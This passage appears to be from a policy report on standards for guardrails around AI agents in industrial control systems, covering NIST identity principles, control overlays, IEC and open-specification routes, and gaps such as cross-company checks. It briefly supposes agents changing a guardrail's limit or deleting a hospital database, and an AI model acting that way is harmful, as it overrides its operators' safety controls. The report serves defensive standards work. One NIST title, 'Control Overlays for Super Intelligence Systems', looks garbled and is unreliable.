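NIST's AI centre launched a separate initiative on agents on 17 February 2026. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it supports industry-led standards, community-led open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST contributes voluntary guidelines and studies of gaps in existing standards. The launch announcement mentions agents that write code, manage calendars and shop, though the centre also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on obstacles to adoption in particular sectors.

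The related work on agent identity has advanced furthest. A concept paper from February drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for identity systems, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, a system separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try, keeps its access temporary, and records its actions in a log that it can't alter. A guardrail needs all three of these features. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

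The demonstrations will cover enterprise and consumer settings, so they may not include a control room. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists standards the project is considering, including MCP and OpenID Connect, but none of those listed is an industrial protocol. The project also leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, although a utility may face this problem when it lets a supplier's agent into its network.

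#### The control overlays and the OT guide

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as requirements for access and logging. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology by selecting controls, changing them, adding guidance or filling in values. For example, the catalogue might require an organisation to keep logs for a period it chooses, and an overlay could set that period at two years.

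NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the only overlay text available was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. The examples of predictive AI in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* include reviewing job applications and assessing credit. The outline also assumes that the organisation has already put in place the moderate set of controls from NIST (2026), which a small water works may not have done.

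The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could make it much harder for an agent to change a guardrail's 4.5-metre limit, but they wouldn't show that the limit was wrong in the first place.

NIST's guide to OT security might be a better place for such advice, because plant engineers already use it. NIST released a draft of the fourth revision in September 2026, with comments open until 30 November. The draft expands the guide's coverage of water systems, but the list of changes in the announcement includes nothing about AI. A short section on checking AI commands would fit in the guide and reach operators who have never heard of an overlay.

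All this guidance is voluntary, but procurement rules and laws can make it binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that procurement rules require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53. Montana's law on AI in critical facilities already cites NIST's framework. If NIST described a guardrail in enough detail, buyers and legislators could cite that description instead of writing their own.

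### Three routes to a standard

#### A general standard with sector profiles

IEC could write the common requirements once and let each industry add its own limits, as it did for functional safety. It completed the first edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, in 2000, then published versions for the process industry in 2003 and for machinery in 2005.

The best argument for a general standard is that some guardrail functions, such as handling old readings and expired approvals, are the same in every sector, so a supplier could build and test them once. It would also cover sectors too small or too poor to write their own standards.

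One argument against this approach is that the committee would have to write general rules before anyone has much experience with guardrails in working plants. If it got one of them wrong, every sector would copy the mistake. IEC standards also commonly take about three years, so a project that began in early 2027 might produce the general part in 2030 and a profile for water in 2033. Utilities are already connecting AI to control systems, and by then they would have built their own ways of checking its outputs.

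#### Sector standards first

Each industry could instead start with its own hazards, as NAMUR and ASTM did. The rule writers would then know what happens when a valve closes too fast, and could test their ideas on real equipment. A mistake would stay within one industry. Each sector's regulator could also adopt the results more easily, since NERC, for example, has no reason to wait for agreement on chemical reactors.

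Separate standards make more work for suppliers and for anyone who later tries to combine them. Fieldbuses, the networks that connect industrial controllers to sensors and valves, had this problem. After years of dispute over a common fieldbus, the IEC published a standard in 2000 that contained eight incompatible types, each with suppliers and customers who didn't want to abandon it. If power, water and chemical companies each buy guardrails with their own formats, a later committee may find it easier to approve all the formats than to choose one.

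#### An open specification that a formal body adopts later

OPC UA took this route. The OPC Foundation released the first parts in 2006, and IEC began publishing them as IEC 62541 in 2010. OpenID Connect, a login standard, took longer. The OpenID Foundation finished it in 2014, and ISO and IEC published its specifications in 2024. The delay barely slowed its adoption, because companies had been using the open version throughout.

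This approach lets developers find out what works before a formal committee fixes the text. An engineer can try a message format on a test tank this year, discover that it lacks a field and add one. Anyone can usually read the specification for free, and small companies can build products without waiting for IEC.

But the early participants make the decisions, and for AI agents these are mostly software companies. By the time IEC's engineers reviewed a rule like AuthZEN's on unknown fields, thousands of products might depend on it. A formal body may also never adopt the specification, and a regulator may be reluctant to cite a text that a private foundation controls.

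For the decision link, the open route looks best, provided that plant engineers join before the format is settled. A good specification already exists, and most of what it lacks is extra fields and rules for handling them. Sector standards are a better place to define hazards, limits and fallbacks, because a mistake can injure someone and the right choices differ between a valve and a breaker. A general IEC standard could later collect what had worked in several sectors. This order gives up some early consistency, but it lets work start before everyone agrees on the whole problem.

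### Parts without an owner

Most pieces of a guardrail standard have a plausible author:

| Part | Body best placed to define it | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | NIST, with SC 42 | Agreement from the industrial bodies |
| Failure limits and independence | IEC subcommittee 65A, with ISA | Data on how often AI agents issue hazardous commands |
| Requests to process plants | NAMUR | Agent developers, and detailed interfaces |
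| Substation commands | IEC TC 57 | A reliable label for AI senders |
| Decision link | OpenID Foundation | Rules for old readings and expiring approvals |
| Interception of tool calls | MCP project | Checks on the plant's side |
| Measurements and equipment commands | OPC Foundation, with IEC | A format for decisions and reasons |
| Protection of the guardrail from attack | ISA and IEC, with ETSI | Treatment of the agent itself as a possible intruder |

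The clearest gap is between the decision link and the equipment link. The OpenID Foundation has a way to write an authorization request, and the OPC Foundation has a way to describe the water level that the request should carry, but neither seems to have a project that joins the two. Because both methods exist, a joint working group could probably connect them in a fairly short document. The group would need at least a few plant operators to explain what happens when a reading is missing.

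The American Water Works Association publishes standards for utilities, including some on security, but water utilities seem to have no counterpart to NAMUR's NE 178. They could use the NAMUR procedure, though they usually have fewer engineers to run it than chemical companies do.

Unlike industry, cloud software has plenty of interfaces for stopping a tool call, but it has no equivalent of IEC 61511 limiting how often a guardrail may fail when an agent tries to delete a hospital's database. Subcommittee 65A has the method for setting such limits, but cloud services are far from its usual work, and the MCP project has no reason to set them.

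Checks for effects that cross company boundaries are even harder to define. IEC can standardise the commands within each substation and NERC can regulate each company, but neither currently defines a check on whether two companies' AI systems are about to shift power onto the same line. A common message format would let the companies exchange their proposed actions, but a grid operator would have to decide which proposal goes first.

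Nobody is yet responsible for the question Hoffman raised either, whether a combined setup can send commands at all. This would be one of the easier things to standardise. The supplier could provide a one-page statement listing every value the AI can write, the path each command takes, and the enforcement point on that path. For the tank, the only value listed might be the level setpoint. The utility could test the statement by trying to change the inlet valve from the agent's account. NIST's profile could recommend such a statement, because telling suppliers what operators need is already one of its aims.
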